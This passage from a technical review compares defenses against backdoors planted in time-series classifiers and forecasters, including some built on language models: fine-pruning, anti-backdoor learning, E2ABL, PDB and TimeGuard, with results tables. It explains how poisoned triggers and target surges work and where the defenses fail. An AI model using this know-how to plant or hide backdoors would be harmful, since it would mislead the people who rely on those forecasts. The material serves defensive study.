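| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack | BackTime |
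|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.625 / 0.633 / 0.600 | 0.608 / 0.624 / 0.566 | 0.641 / 0.647 / 0.614 | 0.594 / 0.623 / 0.600 |
| Weather | 0.716 / 0.733 / 0.646 | 0.711 / 0.727 / 0.711 | 0.770 / 0.799 / 0.745 | 0.743 / 0.762 / 0.720 |
| ETTm1 | 0.664 / 0.671 / 0.607 | 0.676 / 0.688 / 0.624 | 0.658 / 0.664 / 0.613 | 0.623 / 0.636 / 0.579 |

All three do better than the screening methods on average. Fine-pruning beats fine-tuning in all twelve cases, but only by 0.015 on average. Part of that lead may come from the choice of settings, because Nguyen and colleagues tried six combinations for the pruning step and mention no such search for fine-tuning. The lead is also much smaller than the 0.09 that a score could shift if a different undefended model were chosen.

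The small benefit from pruning suggests that these forecasters have few units that only the trigger activates. *Fine-Pruning* reports a similarly small benefit when an attacker deliberately placed the backdoor in filters that clean inputs also use. In forecasting, this overlap may occur without the attacker trying, because the false forecast is a smooth curve that the model's ordinary units can already produce.

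The results differ by forecaster. On Weather under BackTime, fine-tuning raised FEDformer's MAE_P from 8.0 to 69.5, while its clean error fell slightly, from 9.61 to 9.52. It raised SimpleTM's MAE_P only from 15.3 to 17.0. FEDformer clearly stopped following the attacker's target, but MAE_P doesn't show whether it resumed forecasting the real weather or became wrong in another way.

NAD scored below plain fine-tuning in ten of the twelve cases, although it was the stronger repair method on image classifiers. Its penalty may keep the student close to a teacher that fine-tuning has only partly repaired. The response curves may also be less informative in some forecasters. SimpleTM, for example, represents each channel as one token, so positions in its layers need not correspond to moments in time.

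### How much clean data is enough?

Xiang and colleagues varied the amount of clean data when they tested repair methods against BadTime, their attack on long-range forecasters. Their removal rate is 0% if the backdoor is intact and 100% if the repaired model misses the attacker's target by as much as a clean model does. The removal rate is easier to interpret than FDER because FDER doesn't use a clean model as a reference.

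On ETTh1, the hourly counterpart of ETTm1, pruning alone removed 34.2% of the backdoor whatever the amount of clean data. Fine-tuning removed 52.0% with the smallest amount and 88.8% with the largest, which was half the training data. Fine-pruning removed 67.9% and 96.3% with the same amounts, so adding pruning to fine-tuning helped more here than in the previous tests, especially when clean data was scarce. But on Weather, fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning once the defender had 10% or more of the training data.

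A considerable part of the backdoor survived every method at 5% or 10%, the range most tests use. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defender with half the training data has already redone much of the training they outsourced. The clean error stayed within 0.05 of a clean model's in all cases, so the victim couldn't tell from ordinary forecasts whether a repair had worked.

### Certifying a clean subset

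To fine-tune a classifier, the defender mainly needs correct labels. If a cardiologist relabels 50 heartbeats and misses a faint trigger in some of them, those beats do little harm and may even help, because the model learns from them that the trigger doesn't mean "normal". The exception is an attack that puts triggers only on series that already belong to the target class.

A forecaster's correct answer is the next part of the record, so no expert can supply it without knowing the true readings. Nor can the defender simply look for tampering. Spotting it in a time series takes specialist knowledge, and Nguyen and colleagues consider a trusted dataset prohibitively expensive for that reason. Overlapping windows add to the cost. Five percent of the training windows in PEMS03 is about 785. If the defender picks them at random, they cover

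$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%$$

of the record, because each window spans 24 steps. Certifying 5% of the windows would then mean certifying most of the data.

Taking the windows from one continuous block requires far less data, since 785 consecutive windows span only 808 steps, or less than three days. But three days can't include both a full working week and a weekend, so the forecaster may get worse at predicting whatever the block leaves out. The block also can't come from the poisoned record, because the training data contains about 470 injections, less than three hours apart on average. The defender would need readings from before the attacker had access, or from sensors that report through a separate system.

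Small classification datasets can leave a defender with too little clean data for fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also tested feature shift tuning, which resets a classifier's last layer and retrains the whole network, using 2% of the data as the clean subset. Two percent of their 352 UWave training series is seven, too few to include an example of each of the dataset's eight gestures. Their fine-pruning runs used the training set instead, but a defender with a clean copy of that whole set could train a new model.

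### Choosing how far to prune

A researcher who knows the trigger can plot clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) against the share of filters removed and pick the best share to remove. The table shows invented curves for two heartbeat classifiers. In model A, the backdoor uses filters that clean heartbeats rarely activate, and in model B it shares filters with the ordinary task.

| Filters removed | Model A: CA | Model A: ASR | Model B: CA | Model B: ASR |
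|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 99 | 94 | 99 |
| 20% | 94 | 99 | 92 | 97 |
| 40% | 93 | 95 | 88 | 90 |
| 60% | 92 | 8 | 79 | 71 |
| 80% | 74 | 3 | 60 | 52 |

Removing 60% of the filters nearly eliminates the backdoor in model A but lowers clean accuracy by two points. No level of pruning works for model B.

A real defender sees only the CA columns. Someone willing to lose three points of CA would stop pruning at 60% in model A and at 20% in model B, where the backdoor still works on 97% of triggered beats. An early, steady decline in CA suggests that the model has few spare filters for a backdoor to occupy and that pruning won't isolate it. A long flat stretch is less informative, because a clean model with more filters than it needs would have one too.

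Even measuring the CA curve requires enough clean data. With 18 clean series, one extra mistake lowers CA by 5.6 points, so the defender can't measure a three-point loss. Losses in accuracy are easier to measure in forecasting models, because every window yields many numbers to average.

The defender could also plant a known trigger in a copy of the model and measure that trigger's ASR as more of the copy is pruned. But the amount of pruning that removes the planted trigger may be far too little to remove the attacker's, since fine-pruning left TimeTrojan-FGSM with an ASR of 14% to 21% and TSBA with 55% to 63% on the same datasets.

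## Training safely on poisoned data

A defender who controls the training run can try to stop the backdoor from forming, instead of repairing the model afterwards. The best-known method for this, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), doesn't need a clean subset of the data. It uses the training loss, the model's error on each example as it learns.

### Models learn poisoned images first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on clean images fell steadily. A backdoor is easier to learn because the network only has to link a trigger to a label, whereas to recognise dogs it has to learn what many different dogs look like. The loss on poisoned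 images fell faster for stronger attacks. An attacker could choose a trigger that is slower to learn, but it would work less often or require more poisoned images.

Discarding the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs isn't enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and attacks such as Dynamic can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore uses a different objective in each of two stages:

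$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\,\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{late}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat D_c}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat D_p}[\ell]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $D$ is all the training data, $\hat D_p$ contains the examples that ABL isolates, and $\hat D_c$ contains the rest.

In the early stage, training lowers an example's loss until it reaches the threshold $\gamma$, and raises it again if it falls below. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which for a classifier means giving the example's label a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Clean examples stay around $\gamma$, but the model learns poisoned ones so quickly that their loss drops well below it. ABL then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

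In the late stage, the model unlearns the isolated examples by training to raise its loss on them, and it trains normally on the rest. The poisoned examples share a target label, so unlearning a few weakens the backdoor for all of them. Isolating 1% of the training data was enough even when half of it was poisoned.

The subtraction is risky because a classifier's loss has no upper limit, so the second term can outweigh the first. Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran this step for only 20 epochs at a very low learning rate.

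### A second head that catches the backdoor

E2ABL, the end-to-end version by Jiang and colleagues, starts from the same observation. If a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task, a few shallow layers should be enough to learn it. They therefore add a second classification head, made of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, after the second of ResNet-34's four blocks. The main head stays at the end of the network. Training works as follows:

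1. Train the second head on all the data for two epochs.
2. Score each example by how fast its loss fell from one epoch to the next. If $\ell_k$ is its loss in epoch $k$ and $n$ epochs have passed, the score is

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{\ell_{k+1}-\ell_k}{k^2}$$

3. Put the 20% of examples with the steepest falls in a suspicious set. Train the second head on these and the main head on the other 80%.
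4. Take the most suspicious 1% of all examples. The label that the second head predicts most often for them is probably the attacker's. Give each of these examples the main head's most likely other label, and train the main head on them too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after each epoch. When training ends, remove the second head.

A falling loss makes the score negative, so the most negative scores are the most suspicious. The divisor gives early falls more weight. An example whose loss goes from 1.6 to 0.2 to 0.1 scores −1.43, while one whose loss goes from 1.6 to 1.5 to 0.1 scores only −0.45, although both losses fall by 1.5 in total.

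E2ABL has no subtracted term that could grow without limit. On CIFAR-10, replacing the relabelling step with ABL's unlearning lowered clean accuracy (CA) by 3.5 points on average. Omitting both steps raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 8.1 points. For the seven attacks that change labels, relabelling restored the correct class in 63% to 89% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report these checks only for images. It is also unclear how many samples they relabel, because the text describes relabelling only the top 1%, while the published algorithm relabels the entire suspicious set.

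### Both methods work on time-series classifiers

The table gives ASR and then CA, in percent. For each dataset, the first row averages over TSBA and the two versions of TimeTrojan, and the second row covers TSBA alone.

| Dataset | Attack | No defense | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | Average | 92.4 / 75.0 | 9.4 / 81.5 | 6.5 / 82.9 |
| | TSBA | 97.7 / 83.5 | 24.1 / 79.2 | 16.9 / 81.5 |
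| ECG5000 | Average | 91.0 / 90.9 | 4.2 / 92.4 | 3.1 / 95.7 |
| | TSBA | 98.7 / 98.1 | 10.8 / 91.7 | 8.6 / 94.8 |
| UWave | Average | 92.6 / 83.0 | 6.3 / 86.7 | 5.7 / 90.7 |
| | TSBA | 94.1 / 89.7 | 15.3 / 84.8 | 14.6 / 89.3 |

ABL transfers well to time series. It left about the same average ASR there as on the two image datasets in the same study (8.6% and 7.6%). As with images, the model evidently learns a trigger faster than the ordinary task when the data are heartbeats or gestures.

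TSBA was the hardest of the three attacks for both methods. An ASR of 16.9% on ArabicDigits means the backdoor still works, though weakly. An unattacked model misclassifies about 14% of these recordings, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it would give the attacker's label to only about 1.5% of the recordings.

E2ABL's advantage over ABL is mostly in accuracy. On average, its ASR was 1.6 points lower than ABL's and its CA was 2.9 points higher. When there was no attack, ABL lowered CA by 1.3 to 2.3 points and E2ABL by at most 0.2, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the data.

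### How much of E2ABL is specific to time series?

E2ABL is an image defense that works on time-series classifiers, at least on ResNet-34 at a 10% poisoning rate. Jiang and colleagues, who tested it on time series, call it the first backdoor defense for time-series models, but nothing in the method uses the order of the readings or treats channels separately. It uses the same network, second head and cut-offs for photographs and heartbeat recordings. Nguyen and colleagues also note that it doesn't explicitly account for temporal structure.

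Other time-series settings could cause problems. The 20% cut-off relies on the attacker poisoning less than a fifth of the data. Otherwise, some poisoned examples must end up in the main head's training set. In datasets with two classes, the relabelling step can only switch a suspicious example to the other class. If the attacker's label is "normal", every suspicious "normal" heartbeat becomes "abnormal", which corrects the mislabelled beats but also mislabels any clean ones.

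Very common classes may also cause errors, because a model learns them quickly and their clean examples could take up much of the suspicious set. In the TrojanTime experiments by Dong and colleagues, several backdoored models scored exactly 58.4% on clean ECG5000 beats and gave every triggered beat the attacker's label. They probably gave every beat the same label, which would mean that one class makes up 58.4% of the test set. E2ABL lost little accuracy when there was no attack, which suggests that the common class did little harm on the version of ECG5000 that Jiang and colleagues used.

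### Unlearning the series with the strongest response

The defense by Dong and colleagues also uses unlearning, but on the 5% of series that draw the strongest late-layer response, the measure described earlier. They fine-tune the backdoored model for 20 epochs with

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{rest}}-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{isolated}}$$

where $\alpha$ falls steadily from 10 to 1, so that unlearning dominates at first. The table shows averages over two networks, InceptionTime and LSTM-FCN, and three triggers.

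| Dataset | CA, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 93.6 → 93.1 | 74.9 → 15.1 |
| TwoPatterns | 86.1 → 93.6 | 48.6 → 2.5 |
| BirdChicken | 70.8 → 70.0 | 93.3 → 53.3 |
| Coffee | 83.9 → 54.2 | 76.9 → 29.5 |

The defense worked well on ECG5000 and TwoPatterns. Accuracy on TwoPatterns rose because planting the backdoor had lowered it, and further training on real data recovered much of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning might have done the same, but the published results don't compare the two.

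On Coffee, the lower ASR partly reflects a broken classifier. The published percentages fit a test set of 28 spectra, with 15 in the attacker's class and 13 in the other. A model that never gives the attacker's label would have an ASR of 0% and a CA of 13/28, or 46.4%. Two of the three LSTM-FCN models went from a CA of 100% to exactly those figures. Unlearning seems to have made them stop giving the attacker's label altogether, which is the risk of subtracting a loss. Dong and colleagues attribute some of the failures to training sets of about 20 series, where the top 5% is a single series.

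The defense also doesn't fit the paper's own attack. TrojanTime's attacker never alters the training data, so a defender who searched it would find no triggered series to unlearn. The defense is better suited to ordinary data poisoning.

### In forecasting, the loss gap disappears

Nguyen and colleagues tested ABL and a newer image defense, ESTI (enhanced splitting and trap isolation), on forecasters. ESTI repeatedly splits the data into clean and suspicious pools, using a threshold based on the distribution of losses, then trains a separate "trap" on the suspicious pool. The table shows each defense's average FDER across three forecasters. An FDER of 0.5 means no net gain. The table also includes PDB, which doesn't depend on finding low-loss examples.

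| Dataset | Attack | ABL | ESTI | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | 0.493 | 0.454 | 0.693 |
| PEMS03 | FreqBack | 0.501 | 0.475 | 0.652 |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.639 |
| Weather | Random | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.841 |
| Weather | FreqBack | 0.529 | 0.663 | 0.784 |
| Weather | BackTime | 0.539 | 0.507 | 0.827 |
| ETTm1 | Random | 0.529 | 0.637 | 0.766 |
| ETTm1 | FreqBack | 0.582 | 0.607 | 0.663 |
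| ETTm1 | BackTime | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.648 |

ABL and ESTI gave almost no protection on PEMS03, and ESTI took more than four times as long as ordinary training. ESTI scored high in a few cases elsewhere. Against FreqBack on Weather, it scored 0.946 with SimpleTM but only 0.500 and 0.542 with the other two forecasters. With SimpleTM, MAE_P rose from 19.2 to 210.4, and a rise that large may also mean that the triggered forecasts were wildly wrong.

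Training-loss degeneration probably caused these failures. For FEDformer on Weather under BackTime, the losses on poisoned and clean windows met within the first few epochs. These losses are averaged over the poisoned channels only, so dilution by clean channels can't have hidden the gap. ABL and ESTI score whole windows, so dilution is an additional problem for them.

### Continuous targets or overlapping windows?

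Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that forecasters predict continuous values. A classifier has a high loss on a mislabelled heartbeat until it learns the trigger, and then the loss drops sharply. A forecaster can be roughly right about most clean windows early in training, because the next hour of traffic tends to resemble the last. BackTime's false future also starts from the last genuine reading, so a forecast of "no change" is already partly right. The loss therefore has little room to drop suddenly on either clean or poisoned windows.

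The loss also depends on how much the series varies. Suppose a forecaster is off by 0.05 standard deviations on a quiet night window and by 0.2 on a poisoned window whose false surge it has nearly learned. The loss used in these experiments is half the squared error when errors are small, so the night window's loss is 16 times smaller, and ABL would isolate that window instead of the poisoned one.

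The other proposed cause is that windows overlap. In the earlier example, one injection touches 33 windows, but they affect the loss in different ways:

- Six have the whole trigger in their history and at least part of the false surge in their future. These teach the model the backdoor.
- Fifteen have at least one step of the trigger in their future. The model has to predict an arbitrary pattern before seeing all of it, so their loss probably stays high.
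- Twelve have altered readings only in their history, so their correct answer is genuine.

No single loss threshold would put all of these on the same side. Overlap may also slow the learning of the backdoor because the trigger, unlike a sticker on a photograph, doesn't always come with the same label. Depending on where it sits in the window, it can precede a full surge, the rest of a surge, or normal traffic.

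Whether overlap explains the plotted curves depends on which windows count as poisoned. If only perfectly aligned windows count, any hard windows in the clean group would raise its average loss and widen the gap between the two groups instead of closing it. If all 33 count, the hard windows could offset the low loss of the easy ones in the poisoned group's average.

None of the main experiments separates the effect of overlapping windows from that of continuous targets. ABL works on classifiers trained on series that have discrete labels and don't overlap, so temporal inputs alone aren't enough to break it. Forecasting changes both properties at once. To remove the overlap, one could train a forecaster on windows that share no steps and inject triggers only where the forecast begins, although PEMS03 would then provide only about 650 training windows. To remove the continuous target, one could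 keep the overlapping windows and train a model to predict only whether traffic will rise, fall or stay level. If the loss gap returned in only one of these experiments, the property removed in that experiment would be the main cause.

ABL's threshold, $\gamma$, may also be part of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues replaced ABL's classification loss with a forecasting loss and otherwise followed the original procedure. If they also kept $\gamma=0.5$, the early stage could hardly work. On standardised data, a model that always predicts each channel's average has a mean squared error of 1, so its average loss is at most 0.5. ABL would therefore push the loss back up as soon as the forecaster did better than that model. Rescaling the threshold would be easy to test, but it wouldn't create a loss gap between poisoned and clean windows if ordinary training doesn't produce one. TimeGuard addresses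 the missing gap by combining the loss with a measure of how similar windows are to each other.

### PDB plants a backdoor of its own

PDB (proactive defensive backdoor) avoids the problem because it does not need to find the poisoned data. The defender chooses a harmless trigger and a reversible change $h$ to the label, then trains the model to output $h(y)$ instead of $y$ whenever this trigger is present. When the model is used, the defender adds the trigger to every input and reverses the change in the output.

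For a classifier of the ten digits, $h$ could add one to every label, with nine becoming zero. Suppose an input contains both the defender's trigger and the attacker's. If the model responds to the defender's, reversing $h$ gives the correct digit. If it responds to the attacker's and outputs "5", reversing $h$ gives "4", which is probably wrong but isn't what the attacker wanted.

The forecasting version lacks this second layer of protection because $h$ only adds a constant of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 to the standardised series. Subtracting that constant lowers a false surge by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so the attacker would still get nearly the intended forecast. PDB can therefore help only if the defensive trigger stops the attacker's trigger from working.

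PDB's defensive trigger may work by covering up the attacker's trigger. In the version by Nguyen and colleagues, the defensive trigger has a value of −1 over a stretch of every channel. If this stretch replaces the last readings of the history, it erases the attacker's trigger, which would explain why PDB needs to know that trigger's length. But triggered forecasts should then be about as accurate as clean ones, and the results for the Random attack on PEMS03 contradict this. PDB's MAE_P was 118.0 with SimpleTM and 20.3 with TimesNet. If both models had the same targets, then by the triangle inequality used earlier, their average errors on triggered inputs add up to at least 97.6, while their clean errors add up to only 39.1.

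The results on PEMS03 also depend heavily on the forecaster:

| Forecaster | Random | FreqBack | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.601 |
| SimpleTM | 0.913 | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| TimesNet | 0.470 | 0.496 | 0.508 |

PDB protected SimpleTM well by this measure. It did nothing for TimesNet except on Weather, where it scored from 0.630 to 0.795, so its effect doesn't depend only on the forecaster's design. PDB scored 0.847 against BackTime on a PEMS03 forecaster built on a seven-billion-parameter language model.

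PDB transfers only partly. It needs a clean subset, which is hard to certify for forecasting. It also raised the error on clean data by 6% to 16% in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and attack in the table above. In the ninth, FreqBack on Weather, the error rose by 42%, mostly because of TimesNet.

PDB is still the strongest image-derived method in the comparison. Its average FDER over all three datasets and four attacks, including Manhattan, is 0.721, against 0.684 for fine-pruning. But unlike fine-pruning, PDB requires the defender to know the trigger's length, so it might lose its lead in a test where the defender has to guess.

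## Training a forecaster channel by channel with TimeGuard

PDB, the strongest image-derived defense, needs clean data and the length of the attacker's trigger, but TimeGuard needs neither. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for forecasters and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It trains the forecaster on the poisoned data but leaves out the parts it rates as unreliable, rating each channel separately. The code is public, but all the results below come from the designers.

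### A mask over time and channels

A defense that discards whole windows also throws out the genuine readings from channels that the attacker left alone. TimeGuard gives each channel $c$ in each window $t$ its own mask value $m_{t,c}$, which is 1 if it trusts that channel in that window and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}\,\ell\big(f^{(c)}(X_{t,h}),\,x^{(c)}_{t,f}\big)$$

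Here $X_{t,h}$ is the history of all channels, $f^{(c)}$ is the forecast for channel $c$, and $x^{(c)}_{t,f}$ is that channel's recorded future.

Suppose a window covers three sensors and the forecaster's errors on them are 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The third error is large because the attacker wrote a false surge into that sensor's future values. Ordinary training averages all three errors to get a loss of 1.2, which pushes the model to learn the surge. With mask values of 1, 1 and 0, only the first two errors are averaged, so the loss is 0.3 and the surge has no influence.

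The mask hides only the third sensor's future values. The forecaster still receives the whole history, including the trigger, when it predicts the other two sensors, so it is also trained to some extent to forecast correctly when a trigger is present.

The difficulty is choosing the mask without knowing where the poison is. TimeGuard does so in five steps:

1. Train a second network of the same design for ten epochs to predict each window's history from its future. This is called backcasting.
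2. In each channel, list the 20% of windows with the lowest backcasting error.
3. In each channel, list the 20% of windows that least resemble their nearest neighbours.
4. Trust only the windows on both lists, and train the forecaster on them for ten epochs.
5. Train for another 90 epochs. In each one, choose the trusted windows again by distance and loss together, and let their share grow from 20% to 50%.

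### Predicting the past from the future

The backcaster receives the future in reverse order and must reconstruct the history, also in reverse. An attacker plants a link from trigger to target pattern because the forecaster predicts in that direction, but the link need not work backwards. If many different triggers precede the same cone-shaped surge, the trigger can't be determined from the surge alone, so the backcasting error should stay high.

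This argument applies better to BackTime, whose triggers vary, than to the Random attack. Random puts the same trigger before every cone, so a backcaster could learn to reconstruct it.

Low backcasting error may also indicate a quiet window rather than a clean one, because traffic is easy to backcast when few cars are on the road. The list from step 3 probably doesn't correct this, because its distance measure ignores the height of a signal and small random fluctuations at night rarely resemble one another. The first trusted pool could therefore contain many quiet windows.

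It is also small. If the two lists were independent, 4% of windows would be on both, or about 630 of the 15,700 training windows in each PEMS03 channel.

### Measuring how closely windows resemble each other

Attackers repeat themselves. They reuse one target template, and often similar triggers, so poisoned windows should have unusually close neighbours in the poisoned channels. TimeGuard measures resemblance with a weighted correlation between two windows $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the same channel:

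$$r(x_i,x_j)=\frac{\sum_\tau \omega_\tau(x_i[\tau]-\bar x_i)(x_j[\tau]-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_\tau \omega_\tau(x_i[\tau]-\bar x_i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_\tau \omega_\tau(x_j[\tau]-\bar x_j)^2}},\qquad \omega_\tau=\exp\left(-\frac{(\tau-L_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bars denote weighted means, $L_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the history, and $\sigma$ is fixed at 2. The distance is $1-r$, which runs from 0 for identical shapes to 2 for mirror images. A window's score is its mean distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours, where $K$ is 20 or 32.

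The weights peak where the forecast begins and fall quickly on either side, to 0.88 one step away, 0.61 two steps away and 0.14 four steps away. In the earlier example of a four-step trigger and a six-step target pattern, the ten altered steps carry about 99% of the total weight in a perfectly aligned window.

Take four invented windows, reduced to the five steps around the start of the forecast:

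| Window | Readings |
|---|---|
| A, poisoned | 40, 10, 30, 50, 40 |
| B, poisoned | 140, 120, 130, 150, 140 |
| C, clean | 50, 40, 40, 30, 20 |
| D, clean | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 |

With weights of 0.61, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.61, A and B have a correlation of 0.98 and a distance of 0.02, although their levels are far apart. A and C have a correlation of −0.37 and a distance of 1.37. The score works as intended for these two pairs.

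But C and D, two clean windows in which traffic is falling, are only 0.04 apart. Any common, smooth movement has many close neighbours, so the filter treats it like poison. TimeGuard can tolerate some of these mistakes because it never has to treat more than half of the windows as clean.

### Growing the pool by distance and loss

Once the forecaster has trained on the first pool, TimeGuard starts to admit more windows. Let $\gamma$ be the share of all windows to trust in the current epoch, and let $\pi$ be a constant set to 1.25 or 1.5. TimeGuard first selects the $\pi\gamma$ share of windows with the largest neighbour distances. From these, it keeps the windows with the lowest loss until they make up a share $\gamma$ of all windows.

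For a channel with 10,000 windows and $\pi=1.25$, TimeGuard initially takes the 2,500 most unusual windows and keeps the 2,000 that the model predicts best. By the last epoch, it takes 6,250 and keeps 5,000.

TimeGuard treats low loss as a reason to trust a window, whereas ABL treats it as a warning sign. TimeGuard's forecaster has mostly seen trusted data, so it should still predict a false surge badly. But if a few poisoned windows get into the pool, the forecaster starts to learn the backdoor, its loss on the other poisoned windows falls, and more of them get in.

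The distance rule is there to break this cycle. TimeGuard now measures each window's distance to neighbours in the untrusted pool only, where poison should become more concentrated as clean windows leave. A poisoned window then finds many near-copies of itself and stays out. (The lay summary by Nguyen and colleagues on the ICML website describes this step as a comparison with trusted examples, but the published algorithm uses the untrusted ones.)

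The distance rule can exclude only a limited amount of poison. At the end of training, it leaves out 37.5% of windows if $\pi=1.25$ and 25% if $\pi=1.5$. In the earlier example, the model learns the backdoor from six windows per injection. If the attacker injects at 3% of time steps, these windows make up about 18% of the total, which is below both limits. At 5% they would make up about 30%, and with $\pi=1.5$ even a perfect ranking by distance couldn't exclude them all. Nguyen and colleagues tested injection rates up to 4%.

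### A bound on the attacker's error

Nguyen and colleagues support the distance rule with a theorem about a much simpler predictor, the Nadaraya–Watson kernel regressor. It forecasts by averaging the answers of all training windows, with more weight for windows whose histories resemble the new one. The weight is

$$K(u,v)=\exp(-\kappa\|u-v\|^2)$$

where $\kappa$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Let $x$ be a history that contains the trigger and $T(x)$ the future the attacker wants. For a single channel with normalised windows, the forecast $\hat y(x)$ satisfies

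$$\|\hat y(x)-T(x)\|\ \le\ \frac{N_b\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\kappa s^2}}+L\,s$$

- $N_p$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of poisoned and other training windows.
- $s^2$ is the mean squared distance from $x$ to the poisoned histories.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest weight $K$ that any other training history gets.

The theorem assumes that no other training answer is farther than $M$ from $T(x)$, and that the target changes by at most $L$ times the change in the history. Under these assumptions, the forecast must be close to the attacker's target if there are many poisoned histories, all of them are close to the triggered one, and no ordinary history is.

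That is a sufficient condition for a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues take it as a reason to expect tightly clustered poison in successful attacks, but the bound is only an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it doesn't rule out an attack that succeeds with scattered poison.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. At 3% poison, $N_b/N_p$ is about 32, so the first term falls below $M$ only if $e^{-\kappa s^2}$ is more than 32 times $\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ is a maximum, a single ordinary window that resembles the triggered one is enough to make $\varepsilon$ too large for this condition to hold.

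The theorem relates to real networks only by analogy. Very wide networks can behave like kernel methods under certain conditions, but FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet do not predict by averaging their training answers, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also uses a different distance from TimeGuard's, which includes the future and gives most weight to the steps around the forecast's start. The measurement on the Weather data described earlier is better evidence for clustering.

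### Results beside the best image-derived method

The table compares TimeGuard's FDER with the highest score of any image-derived defense in the same test, averaged over three forecasters. The last column gives the change in clean error that TimeGuard caused.

| Dataset | Attack | TimeGuard | Best image-derived | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | 0.868 | 0.693 (PDB) | +1.7% |
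| PEMS03 | Manhattan | 0.854 | 0.708 (PDB) | +0.7% |
| PEMS03 | FreqBack | 0.847 | 0.652 (PDB) | +0.3% |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | 0.808 | 0.639 (PDB) | +2.5% |
| Weather | Random | 0.942 | 0.841 (PDB) | −5.6% |
| Weather | Manhattan | 0.800 | 0.745 (PDB) | −4.5% |
| Weather | FreqBack | 0.919 | 0.799 (fine-pruning) | +6.8% |
| Weather | BackTime | 0.874 | 0.827 (PDB) | −0.5% |
| ETTm1 | Random | 0.881 | 0.766 (PDB) | +8.0% |
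| ETTm1 | Manhattan | 0.849 | 0.688 (fine-pruning) | +9.5% |
| ETTm1 | FreqBack | 0.736 | 0.664 (fine-pruning) | +18.3% |
| ETTm1 | BackTime | 0.652 | 0.648 (PDB) | +13.8% |

TimeGuard scores best in all twelve comparisons, with a mean of 0.836 against PDB's 0.721. But the abstract's two main claims, that TimeGuard raises MAE_P to 1.96 times the leading baseline's and keeps clean error within 5%, are based on averages for PEMS03. On ETTm1 under BackTime, its MAE_P is only 1.5% higher than PDB's, and clean error rises by almost 14%.

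On one forecaster, FEDformer, TimeGuard did worse in that test than four other defenses. It scored 0.582, against 0.694 for NAD, 0.687 for fine-tuning, 0.686 for fine-pruning and 0.664 for PDB. Those four use clean data and TimeGuard does not, so someone who has reliable clean data for a small set of channels might do better with a simple repair method.

Channel-by-channel selection may help less on ETTm1, which has only seven channels. It is also possible that even a forecaster with no backdoor would not score much higher, which would leave little room for improvement.

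### Has the backdoor gone?

Nguyen and colleagues also ran TimeGuard on SegRNN (a recurrent network), SOFTS and TimeMixer (built mainly from linear layers), and AutoTimes, which turns a language model into a forecaster. The table shows MAE_P on PEMS03 before and after the defense.

| Forecaster | Random | BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 15.0 → 100.4 | 10.8 → 41.2 |
| SimpleTM | 19.0 → 173.7 | 9.1 → 36.6 |
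| TimesNet | 19.4 → 39.9 | 22.7 → 40.1 |
| SegRNN | 9.0 → 205.0 | 6.9 → 33.9 |
| SOFTS | 2.9 → 170.2 | 3.2 → 33.3 |
| TimeMixer | 19.9 → 220.3 | 21.1 → 33.7 |
| AutoTimes with GPT-2 | 19.3 → 216.0 | 6.2 → 32.0 |
| AutoTimes with OPT-1.3B | 22.9 → 221.1 | 6.2 → 33.9 |

TimeGuard's most encouraging result is in the BackTime column. Across the eight forecasters, MAE_P ranged from 3.2 to 22.7 before the defense and was between 32 and 41 afterwards. A good forecast has an MAE_P near the distance between the true future and the attacker's target, whichever network produces it. We would therefore expect eight quite different networks to have similar values if TimeGuard had mostly removed the backdoor.

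This also makes their FDERs a poor measure of how well TimeGuard worked on each model. SOFTS scored 0.917 and TimeMixer 0.687, although both ended at about the same MAE_P. The scores differ because the attack on TimeMixer was weak even without TimeGuard.

Under the Random attack, seven of the eight forecasters ended above 100. The targets follow the same rule in both attacks, so the true distance is probably near 35 here too. If so, most of these forecasts are badly wrong, even if the backdoor is gone. They are still failed forecasts, but for a traffic centre they are better than a believable false surge, because an operator can spot an absurd forecast.

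### What the parts contribute

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard in turn and measured FDER on PEMS03:

| Version | Random | BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Whole windows instead of channels | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| Without the distance filter at the start | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Without the backcasting filter | 0.865 | 0.796 |
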